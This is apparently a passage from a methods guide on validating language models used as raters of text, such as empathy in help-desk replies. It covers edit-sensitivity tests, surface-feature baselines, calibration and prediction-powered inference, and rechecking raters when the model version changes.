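The models gave graded scores, and the researchers chose how large a difference had to be to count as a change of verdict. They set this so that every model had an invariance of at least 0.90, because otherwise a model with erratic scores would have looked more sensitive. Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319, so the models missed about two-thirds of the overstatements. The most sensitive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.561.

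Sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121 with an interval from 0.052 to 0.189. Sensitivity was higher for scope in all seven models, though in one the gap was only 0.003. The size of the edits does not explain the gap, since the typical change in length was 5.0% for scope and 5.3% for strength.

The low overall sensitivity is better supported than the division into strength and scope edits. The models detected the removal of stated conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four types of scope edit. A different grouping that the researchers tried afterwards fitted the results slightly better. Most of the seven models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might detect more edits.

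#### Explanations and reversed criteria

An earlier study, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), combined both kinds of edit in 2,400 altered answers, 516 of which deserved the same score as the original. On average, the five models tested missed more than half of the drops in quality. Some of the models' explanations correctly identified the error even though the score had not changed. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two similar cases in the marking of students' mathematics, where the model named the key error but still gave too many points. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the score depends on it, so the help desk should test the score itself.

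A researcher can also keep the text and change the criterion, as in the test that swaps two anchors. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 health conversations. Reversing the criterion should have reversed the verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty reversals may account for some of the failures despite a manual check.

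### Surface features as a baseline

Before treating agreement with human labels as evidence, a company can test how well a program that cannot judge the construct predicts the same labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used three such programs to pick the preferred answer in each pair, where guessing would be right half the time. One used only the length of an answer, another used ten simple counts, such as those of punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of letters.

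| Public set | Pairs predicted correctly from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

The paper gives its range of 55–67% for five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no such figure. Sequences of letters also carry some content, so the 67.4% does not reflect style alone. RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove a surface cue. It was designed to keep models from gaining by preferring long answers, but the shorter answer is now correct in 59.7% of pairs.

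When a baseline that uses only surface features matches many of the labels, a model's agreement with those labels cannot rule out that the model relies on surface features too, though the high baseline does not prove that it does. A model that matched 67% of MT-Bench's votes would have done no better than a program that did not assess the quality of the answers.

The help desk can run the same check on its calibration slice. Suppose that reply length correlates 0.45 with the human empathy scores and 0.70 with the model's, which in turn correlate 0.60 with the human scores. The partial correlation between model and human scores, controlling for length, is

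(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.45) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.45²)) = 0.45

The model's scores therefore share something with the human scores besides length. Adjusting for length may remove too much, as with the neutral interview question, because naming a difficulty takes words. The paired edits avoid this problem by changing empathy while keeping length the same.

### Grain calibration

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) proposes grain calibration as another way to examine what a score depends on. Researchers split a construct into the conditions its theory requires, turn each into a yes-or-no question, and combine the answers by an explicit rule. The "grain" is how finely they split the construct. Each question should be simple enough for the model to answer reliably, but still correspond to something in the theory.

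Pita's example is "care", one of the basic moral concerns in moral foundations theory. The model must answer whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on the suffering, and it must quote the words that support each answer. A clinical report of an injury could meet the first two conditions but not the third, so it would not count as care.

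The researcher then fits a rule that predicts the human codes from the answers, and compares the weights with the theory. If the question about suffering had nearly all the weight and the one about stance almost none, the rule's codes would depend mainly on words about harm, however well they matched the human codes. The researcher would revise the questions and fit the rule again. As a second check, the researcher compares the rule's performance with that of a single prompt containing the whole definition. A large gap suggests that the single prompt's codes depend on something outside the stated conditions.

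#### The demonstration on authority

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* contains no data of its own. A demonstration followed in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026), which tested AMALIA, a model that Portugal built with public money. The construct was authority, another moral concern, and the rule was fixed in advance instead of fitted:

(authority or social order present AND (stance on obedience OR judgement of a power-holder)) OR stance on hierarchy or tradition as values

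The models coded 748 Reddit comments translated into Portuguese, and the human codes came from the English originals. The table gives F1, which is 2 × correct positives / (2 × correct positives + false positives + missed positives).

| Model | Single prompt | Separate questions and rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, 9 billion parameters | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
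| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

On the 448 comments reserved for the registered test, AMALIA's gap was 0.358 (interval 0.287 to 0.434). Pita concludes that the theory accounts for only about half of AMALIA's performance and that shortcuts probably account for the rest.

The single-prompt scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the 748 comments are positive and answering yes to all of them would give an F1 of 2 × 374 / (2 × 374 + 374) = 0.67. AMALIA also found an authority or a social order in only 17.9% of the test comments, even though the question covered police, parents, God and laws, so the gap may arise because it is bad at answering the separate questions. In that case, the gap would show that AMALIA cannot justify its codes condition by condition, but not how it reached them. Pita also accepts that a gap near zero would not prove that the single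 prompt works through the conditions.

Pita had revised the questions over seven rounds using the human codes for the English versions of these comments, so GPT-OSS's small gap is not a fully independent success. The evidence for particular shortcuts comes from Claude Fable 5, which attributed 36 of 46 clear false positives to cues such as general moral outrage. That model's two readings, made under opposing instructions, agreed only 63% of the time, and a third settled the differences. The study covers one construct in one collection of texts, so how well the method works elsewhere is still unknown.

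At the help desk, the four yes-or-no questions from the construct map can serve as the conditions. If the single prompt's scores correlate 0.60 with the human scores and the combined answers correlate 0.57, the stated levels are enough to produce almost the same agreement. If the combined answers correlate only 0.35, the company can use paired edits to find which condition the model misjudges.

### Known groups and outside criteria

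A known-group test compares sets of items that should differ on the construct. The help desk could ask experienced agents to answer the same 30 customers twice, once impersonally and once responsively, at about the same length. The model's scores should differ clearly between the two sets, but not between replies by native and non-native writers that have the same content.

Comparing groups that already exist is riskier, because they differ in many ways and the model's errors may vary with those differences. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 codes, the errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. For educational ambition, the errors alone were large enough to reverse a relationship. A program trained on the human codes had this problem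 with only one code, so task difficulty does not explain the pattern. A researcher who expected the false difference these errors created would have taken it as evidence that the scores were valid.

An outside criterion is an outcome that doesn't come from a rater. Pita also reports a study by Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only about 0.12 with whether the two people exchanged contact details. The outcome also revealed a shared mistake that comparing the raters with each other would have missed. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. The low correlation with the outcome may also arise because a short transcript reveals little and because exchanging details depends on both people.

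The help desk could use its customer survey as the outside criterion and analyse solved and unsolved cases separately. Otherwise, a model that gave higher scores for working fixes could appear to measure empathy.

### Freiesleben's case for a network of predictions

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that before building a test of what language models can do, researchers should state which groups should differ and which outcomes the scores should predict. A researcher who wants to measure reasoning, for example, would first state which narrow tasks belong to it and predict that it correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researcher would then build a test of each task, combine the results, and check whether the correlations match the predictions.

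Freiesleben compares three accounts of construct validity:

- The nomological account, which Freiesleben favours, is Cronbach and Meehl's: a construct gets its meaning from its network of expected relations.
- The inferential account, from Messick and later Michael Kane, asks whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Freiesleben objects that it gives little help in defining a complex construct.
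- Denny Borsboom's causal account requires the property to exist and differences in it to cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben finds this hard to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for one to possess reasoning as an internal attribute.

The accounts can work together. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network.

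For a model used as a rater, the causal account is easier to apply than Freiesleben's argument suggests. Empathy here is a property of the reply, so an editor can change it and see whether the score changes. Borsboom's objection that correlations are never enough is also stronger here. If longer replies tend to be more empathetic and to leave customers more satisfied, a program that only counts words could produce both predicted correlations. The help desk needs both the nomological network, to decide what to test, and the edits, to find out what changes the score.

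When a prediction fails, Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first, because the methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. The help desk should likewise check its edits and its prompt before it changes the definition of empathy. If it redefined empathy whenever the model's scores disagreed with a prediction, no result could count against the model.

### Human raters also use surface cues

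A defender of model raters could reply that people are swayed by appearances too, and sometimes more than a model is. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, provide some support. They tested a system that scores short answers about handling difficult situations at work or in study. Language models identify relevant features of an answer, and a regression model trained on human ratings turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers, which originally averaged 3.11:

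| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Restating the scenario, which made answers 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Repeating the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Altering 30% of the characters | 2.98 |
| Pairing the answer with a different question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Pairing it with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

The test was not meant to measure spelling, but Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which spelling errors had a large effect on human raters. Both authors work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. Average scores can also stay stable while individual scores move in opposite directions. Answering the wrong question is a much larger change than deleting "may", so the results do not show how the system would respond to a minimal edit. They do show that a preference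 for long answers is not inevitable.

For a fair comparison, the help desk should give its human raters the same edited replies, one at a time and mixed with others. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* does not show how well people would do on this task, because its annotators compared two sentences side by side, while the models appear to have graded each sentence separately. Suppose the help desk's human raters have an invariance of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.75, compared with 0.92 and 0.40 for the model. Irrelevant edits then affect the model's scores less, but the model misses far more changes in empathy. If the model and the human raters had similar results, the company could reasonably use the model in place of another human rater.

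If human raters and the model both gave extra credit for a stock apology, that would not make the apology part of empathy. The error may also do more damage when the model makes it. Human raters' habits differ and partly cancel out, but one model applies the same bias to all 1,000 replies. Agents who discover that bias can add the apology to every reply they write.

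## Correcting scores with the human ratings and rechecking after changes

Before a company uses the calibration slice to correct its model's scores, it has to decide whether it needs accurate individual scores or only an accurate summary of them. The help desk needs an accurate score for each reply if it is choosing replies for staff training. For a monthly report on empathy, it needs only an accurate average or proportion, which can still be accurate even if many individual scores are wrong.

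The examples below use new invented figures for empathy. On the 200 shared replies, the model's scores average 3.88 with a standard deviation of 0.70. The human scores, each the mean of two raters' scores, average 3.41 with a standard deviation of 1.00. The model and human scores correlate at 0.58.

### Correcting each reply's score

The usual methods use the shared replies to build a rule that converts model scores into human scores, then apply the rule to the other 800 replies.

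- A mean offset subtracts the average difference between the model and the human raters, here 0.47 points.
- Linear equating fits a straight line. Regression chooses the line with the smallest squared error. Another version chooses the line that gives the corrected scores the same average and spread as the human scores.
- Isotonic regression takes the average human score at each model score and requires only that the corrected score never falls as the model's score rises. Where the averages break this requirement, it merges neighbouring groups.

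| Model's score | Replies | Average human score | Offset | Regression line | Line with matched spread | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.50 | 1.53 | 1.85 | 0.72 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 38 | 2.30 | 2.53 | 2.68 | 2.15 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 124 | 3.61 | 3.53 | 3.51 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| 5 | 30 | 4.24 | 4.53 | 4.34 | 5.01 | 4.24 |

The 8 replies with a model score of 2 have a slightly higher average human rating than the 38 with a score of 3, probably by chance, so isotonic regression gives all 46 the same value. The linear correction that matches the spread of the human ratings produces two values outside the 1-to-5 scale.

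If the company gave every reply the average human score, its typical error would be 1.00 point. The typical error is 0.82 with the offset, 0.81 with the regression line, 0.78 with isotonic regression and 0.92 with the line with matched spread. Isotonic regression would probably lose some of its small lead on new replies, because a flexible rule also fits chance features of the replies used to fit it.

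The remaining error is large because none of these rules can correct how the model ranks the replies. Suppose the model gives two replies a 4, and the human raters give one a 2 and the other a 5. Every rule gives both replies the same corrected score. If the model gives the worse reply a 5 and the better one a 4, no rule whose corrected scores rise with the model's scores can reverse their order. For the same reason, Lin's depression raters still disagreed on a fifth of participants after recalibration.

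A correction needs information besides the score to change the order. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a correction that also uses a numerical representation of the text. This correction searches for kinds of answers on which the model's confidence is systematically too high or too low, such as answers much longer than the ones they are compared with. It can reverse the model's choice between two answers.

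A more flexible correction needs more human ratings. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, combined the outputs of up to seven models. In 16 of 20 comparisons, simple rules such as a calibrated average had lower error than a table with a separate entry for every pattern of outputs. The table did better in artificial data where the combination of outputs mattered and there were enough labels to fill its entries. With 200 human ratings, the help desk should start with an offset or a straight line, and test anything more elaborate on replies it did not use for fitting.

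### The sensitivity-specificity correction

Suppose the company wants to know what share of its replies name the customer's difficulty, and the model answers yes or no. The human answers count as the truth. The model's sensitivity is the share of true yes replies that it marks yes, and its specificity is the share of true no replies that it marks no. If θ is the true share, the model's share of yes answers, p, should be

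p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The human raters mark 80 of the 200 shared replies yes and 120 no. The model also marks yes on 64 of the 80, a sensitivity of 0.80, and no on 84 of the 120, a specificity of 0.70. It marks 52% of the other 800 replies yes, so the corrected share of yes replies among those 800 is (0.52 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.44.

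The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. The help desk's J of 0.50 doubles errors, and a J of 0.10 would multiply them by ten.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works for averages as well as shares. It takes the model's average on the unlabelled replies and adds the average difference between human and model scores on the shared ones:

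estimate = model's average on the unlabelled replies + average of (human − model) on the shared replies

If the model averages 3.92 on the 800 unlabelled replies, the estimate is 3.92 + (3.41 − 3.88) = 3.45. The two parts come from separate replies, so their variances add. The differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 0.82, which gives

standard error = √(0.70² / 800 + 0.82² / 200) = 0.063

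The human ratings alone give 3.41 with a standard error of 1.00 / √200 = 0.071. The model's scores alone give 3.92 with a standard error of 0.025, so their 95% interval, 3.87 to 3.97, is narrow but almost certainly wrong.

These formulas treat the 1,000 replies as a sample of everything the help desk writes. If the company only needs the average for these 1,000, it already has human scores for a fifth of them, so the estimate becomes 3.44 and the standard errors fall to 0.052 with the model's scores and 0.063 without them.

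#### Weighting the model's scores

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's scores by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average on unlabelled replies − model's average on shared replies)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 gives the human average. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model's scores are biased. The best weight is

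λ = share of replies without human scores × correlation × human SD / model SD = 0.8 × 0.58 × 1.00 / 0.70 = 0.66

With this weight, the estimate is 3.41 + 0.66 × 0.04 = 3.44 and the standard error is 0.060.

Without the weight, a poor model can make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. With the help desk's standard deviations, this happens when the correlation is below 0.44. It also happens in the yes-or-no example:

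| Method | Estimated share | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 40% | 3.5 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 44% | 7.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | 42% | 4.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 41% | 3.1 |

#### When the model's scores help

The gain at a correlation of 0.58 is small because the differences between human and model scores vary almost as much as the human scores do (0.82 against 1.00). The company still has to estimate the average difference from 200 replies, and the error in that average accounts for 85% of the variance of the unweighted estimate. More unlabelled replies would not reduce that part of the variance.

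Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human ratings that would be equally precise without the model:

equivalent ratings = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n / N))

n is the number of items with human ratings, N is the total number of items, and r is the correlation. For the help desk, this is 200 / (1 − 0.58² × 0.8) = 274.

| Correlation | Worth of 200 human ratings among 1,000 replies | Worth of 200 human ratings among 20,000 replies |
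|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 216 | 220 |
| 0.58 | 274 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 410 | 546 |
| 0.90 | 568 | 1,010 |

The gain is therefore large when the model's scores follow the human scores closely and most replies have no human score. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and using only the human ratings when r² is below 0.2. The help desk's r² of 0.34 falls between these thresholds.

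### What comparisons of the estimators found

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these corrections in simulations with 2,000 yes-or-no items, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The uncorrected share was biased in most settings, and its intervals often missed the true value. The sensitivity-specificity correction still had noticeable bias with 20 labels. When the model's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the unweighted method's. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, the sensitivity-specificity correction has higher variance than prediction-powered inference unless the model is perfect.

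Chen and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Claude Opus 4 faced three other models in 414 to 494 comparisons each. In each of 1,000 random splits, they treated 10% of the votes as known. In some cases, the 90% interval from uncorrected scores never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the sensitivity-specificity correction. But the 41 to 49 known votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide by the usual formula, so the model ratings seem to have added no precision. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise found only a marginal gain from PPI++ on human preferences, because the model's preferences correlated weakly with them.

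#### Small samples

Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human ratings, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each group. For so few ratings, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests calculating confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many resampled versions of the data, because the normal approximation becomes poor. But Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow in simulations with fewer than 100 items.

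Another danger is using the same human ratings both to fit a correction and to estimate its error. If the company fits an isotonic rule to the 200 replies and then measures the rule's average error on them, that average will always be zero, and the interval will be too narrow. In a simulation with 200 labelled items in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting, which splits the labelled items into parts and measures the error on each part with a rule fitted to the others, raised this to 94.0%.

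#### Comparing two groups

A correction that works for the whole set can fail for a comparison between two teams, because the model may treat their replies differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 5 percentage points higher. The judge model, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler used the same sensitivity-specificity correction for both, the estimate for Gemma was 33 points lower than for Qwen, with an interval from 19 to 49 points lower. PPI++ with labels for each model's own answers correctly placed Gemma higher, but it estimated the difference at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points did not include the true difference of 5 points.

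The shared correction also produced a false difference on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. A non-significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify using the same correction for both models.

Even a model that agrees closely with human raters can lead to false findings of a difference between groups. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges on five-point scales, tests on uncorrected scores gave the most false positives when weighted kappa was about 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a consistent rater adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one group becomes statistically significant. A company that compares two teams should have people rate a random sample from each and use those ratings to correct each team's average separately.

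### Worker ratings and the limits of correction

The help desk's model explains about a third of the variance in the human scores. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show what correction can do when model and human scores are much more weakly related. Their October 2026 audit drew on 45,796 ratings of AI-written responses to workplace tasks, made by US workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. The workers used a nine-point scale on which 7 meant good enough to use without edits, so Lyu and Thompson counted scores of 7 or more as acceptable. They tested 33 combinations of model and method on 4,501 of the ratings.

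#### The scale error

All 33 raters ordered pairs of responses better than chance. When the workers gave the two responses in a pair different scores, 25 of the raters agreed with the workers' ordering at least 60% of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement. The best rater reached 65.8%. A simple program based on word frequencies, trained on 36,649 worker ratings, reached 64.3%.

The scores themselves were much further from the workers'. Every rater's average differed significantly from the workers' average, and 29 of the 33 were lower.

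| Rater | Correctly ordered pairs | Mean difference from workers (points) | Responses rated acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | – | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one response at a time | 59.6% | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54.5% | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |

Opus and the fine-tuned Qwen were equally good at ordering pairs, but their average scores differed by 4.4 points. GPT-OSS had almost the right average, but it overestimated the acceptable share by 17 percentage points because many of its scores were close to the cut-off.

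The company should therefore choose a rater by how accurately it estimates the figure that the company will report. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a rater using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The average error in the acceptable share was 10.5 percentage points when they chose by correctly ordered pairs, 17.3 when they chose by mean difference, and 5.8 when they chose by the error in the acceptable share itself.

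A change can improve a model's agreement with human raters on single responses but weaken it on task averages. When the fine-tuned Qwen scored about five responses together, after seeing scored examples, its correlation with workers' scores for single responses rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with their average scores for whole tasks fell from 0.215 to 0.096. Scores given side by side may mostly rank the responses within a set, and so show little about how good the whole set is. Both changes reappeared in a registered test on new tasks and workers, but the models without fine-tuning showed no clear fall in the correlation for whole tasks.

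#### Calibration and the constant that did as well

Isotonic regression reduced the mean difference to 0.003 points or less for every rater with nearly complete scores. But a constant equal to the average of the other workers' ratings worked equally well, without any model. Removing the mean difference therefore shows only that the correction used the human average.

Applying the cut-off of 7 to the corrected scores still gave the wrong share of acceptable responses. The median error was 24.0 percentage points for the raw scores, 11.2 after subtracting an offset, 11.6 after fitting a line and 10.7 after isotonic regression. Corrected scores cluster around the average, so they misstate how many responses lie beyond a cut-off. The same problem appears in the help-desk table, where 77% of the shared replies have a model score of at least 4, but only the 15% that the model scored 5 still reach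 4 after isotonic regression. Lyu and Thompson removed almost all the error by estimating the probability that a worker would give each response at least a 7, then averaging those probabilities. Again, a constant did equally well on the overall share.

To show that the model contributes something, a company has to check how well the corrected scores predict individual human ratings. In the audit, the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in those ratings. The typical error was 1.85 points, barely less than the standard deviation of the workers' ratings, which was 1.94.

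#### No gain in label efficiency

Lyu and Thompson also tested whether the raters' scores could reduce the number of worker ratings needed. They used prediction-powered inference with cross-fitted isotonic regression, treating between 5% and 50% of the tasks as labelled. The confidence intervals were 2–12% wider than those from worker ratings alone. Raw scores with an estimated best weight did slightly better, with the standard deviation of the estimate ranging from 4% lower to 2% higher. With a weight of 1, the standard deviation was up to 80% higher.

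This agrees with the theory. If the scores explain at most 8.5% of the variance, even an unlimited supply of unlabelled responses can reduce the standard error by only 1 − √(1 − 0.085), or about 4%.

Each response had only one worker rating, so part of the unexplained variance comes from disagreement among workers rather than model error. With more ratings per response, the models might explain more than 8.5% of the variance in the average worker rating. But random disagreement does not explain the differences in average scores. The audit cannot show whether Opus was too severe or the workers too lenient, and calibrating to the workers' ratings would reproduce any leniency in them.

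### Rechecking after a change

A correction applies only to the rater for which the company estimated it. The essay audit found that severity shifted between versions of the same model, and scoring can change in other ways too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same instructions. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single offset could describe the change. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments about each one.

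Zhang and Yang propose rescoring a fixed set of anchor items (items with known human scores) and checking for three problems in this order:

| Problem | Sign on the anchor items | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The new version hardly distinguishes the items | More than half of the scores are the same, or good and poor items get similar averages | Do not use it |
| The order has changed | The two versions rank the items less alike than repeated runs of either version do | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
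| Only the level has changed | More than 10% of the items cross the cut-off | Recalibrate |

They set these limits after seeing much of their data, then applied them to two new pairs of models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rule required recalibration. The shift was 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 anchor items but 0.73 on a larger pool, where 33% of proposals crossed the cut-off. Recalibration reduced that to 19%. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchor items than in the pool. The anchor items did not represent the pool because half of them were proposals chosen for being clean or flawed. The help desk can avoid this problem by using its 200 randomly drawn replies as anchor items.

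The procedure for the help desk would be:

1. Use a dated model version, not a name that always points to the latest one, and record the prompt, answer format, settings and scoring rule.
2. Keep the 200 replies and their human scores unchanged, and leave them out of the prompt.
3. Score them twice with the current rater and save both sets of scores, since the provider may withdraw the model.
4. After any change to the model, prompt or settings, rescore the 200 replies before using the new scores, and compare them with the saved ones.
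5. If the new rater passes, estimate a new correction from its scores and the existing human ratings.
6. Collect some new human ratings regularly, because the replies themselves can change.

The anchor items cannot replace new human ratings, because if the company launches a product and customers start asking different questions, the model may score the new replies wrongly while its scores for the old ones stay the same. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that sends about 300 items to human raters each week, with extra items from new parts of the catalogue. The system also keeps the previous scoring guide in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

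#### Telling a changed model from changed replies

If the average empathy score falls, either the replies have become worse or the rating model has become stricter. Fixed anchor items help to separate these explanations because their scores can change only if the rater changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this method to monitor a stream of scores. The method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the effect of a stricter prompt in 110 of 120.

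A company that checks the anchor items continually should not run an ordinary 5% test each time, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, repeated tests raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running total for each trait and direction of change. Each total starts at 1 and tends to grow only if the gap between model and human scores moves away from its original value. With three traits and two directions, raising an alarm when any total reaches 120 (6 / 0.05) keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. A company that checks only after known changes can use an ordinary paired test.

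#### How many anchor items a check needs

For a paired test, the number of items is approximately

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × SD / shift)²

SD is the standard deviation of the differences between each item's old and new scores. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 1.28 for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the shift.

Suppose a school marks essays out of 1,000 and wants to detect a shift of 50 points. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 80, the school needs ((1.96 + 1.28) × 80 / 50)² = 26.9, or about 27 essays. To detect a shift of 25 points, it would need about 108. If the help desk wants to detect a shift of 0.25 points and its differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, it needs about 61 replies.

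These numbers are enough to detect a change in the average. Zhang and Yang say their whole check needs at least about 24 anchor items, and they advise a larger check when a result is close to a limit.

### What to report

The following list combines the checklists of Lyu and Thompson, Fiedler and Arawjo with the checks described above:

- the construct, and whether the result is a score for each item, an average, a share or a comparison between groups
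- the exact model version, prompt, answer format, settings and scoring rule
- how many items have human ratings, how the researchers chose them, and whether they kept them separate from the items used to develop the prompt
- who the human raters were, how many rated each item, and how well they agreed
- the correlation, mean difference and ratio of spreads between model and human scores, with intervals, and the full table of model scores against human scores
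- for yes-or-no scores, the sensitivity, specificity and J, separately for each group in a comparison
- the correction method, how the researchers tested it on items not used to fit it, and how well a constant and a simple measure such as length did on the same items
- the uncorrected estimate, the corrected estimate and the estimate from human ratings alone, each with an interval
- for a comparison, whether each group had its own human ratings
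- the date and result of the latest check on the anchor items, and any change to the rater since then
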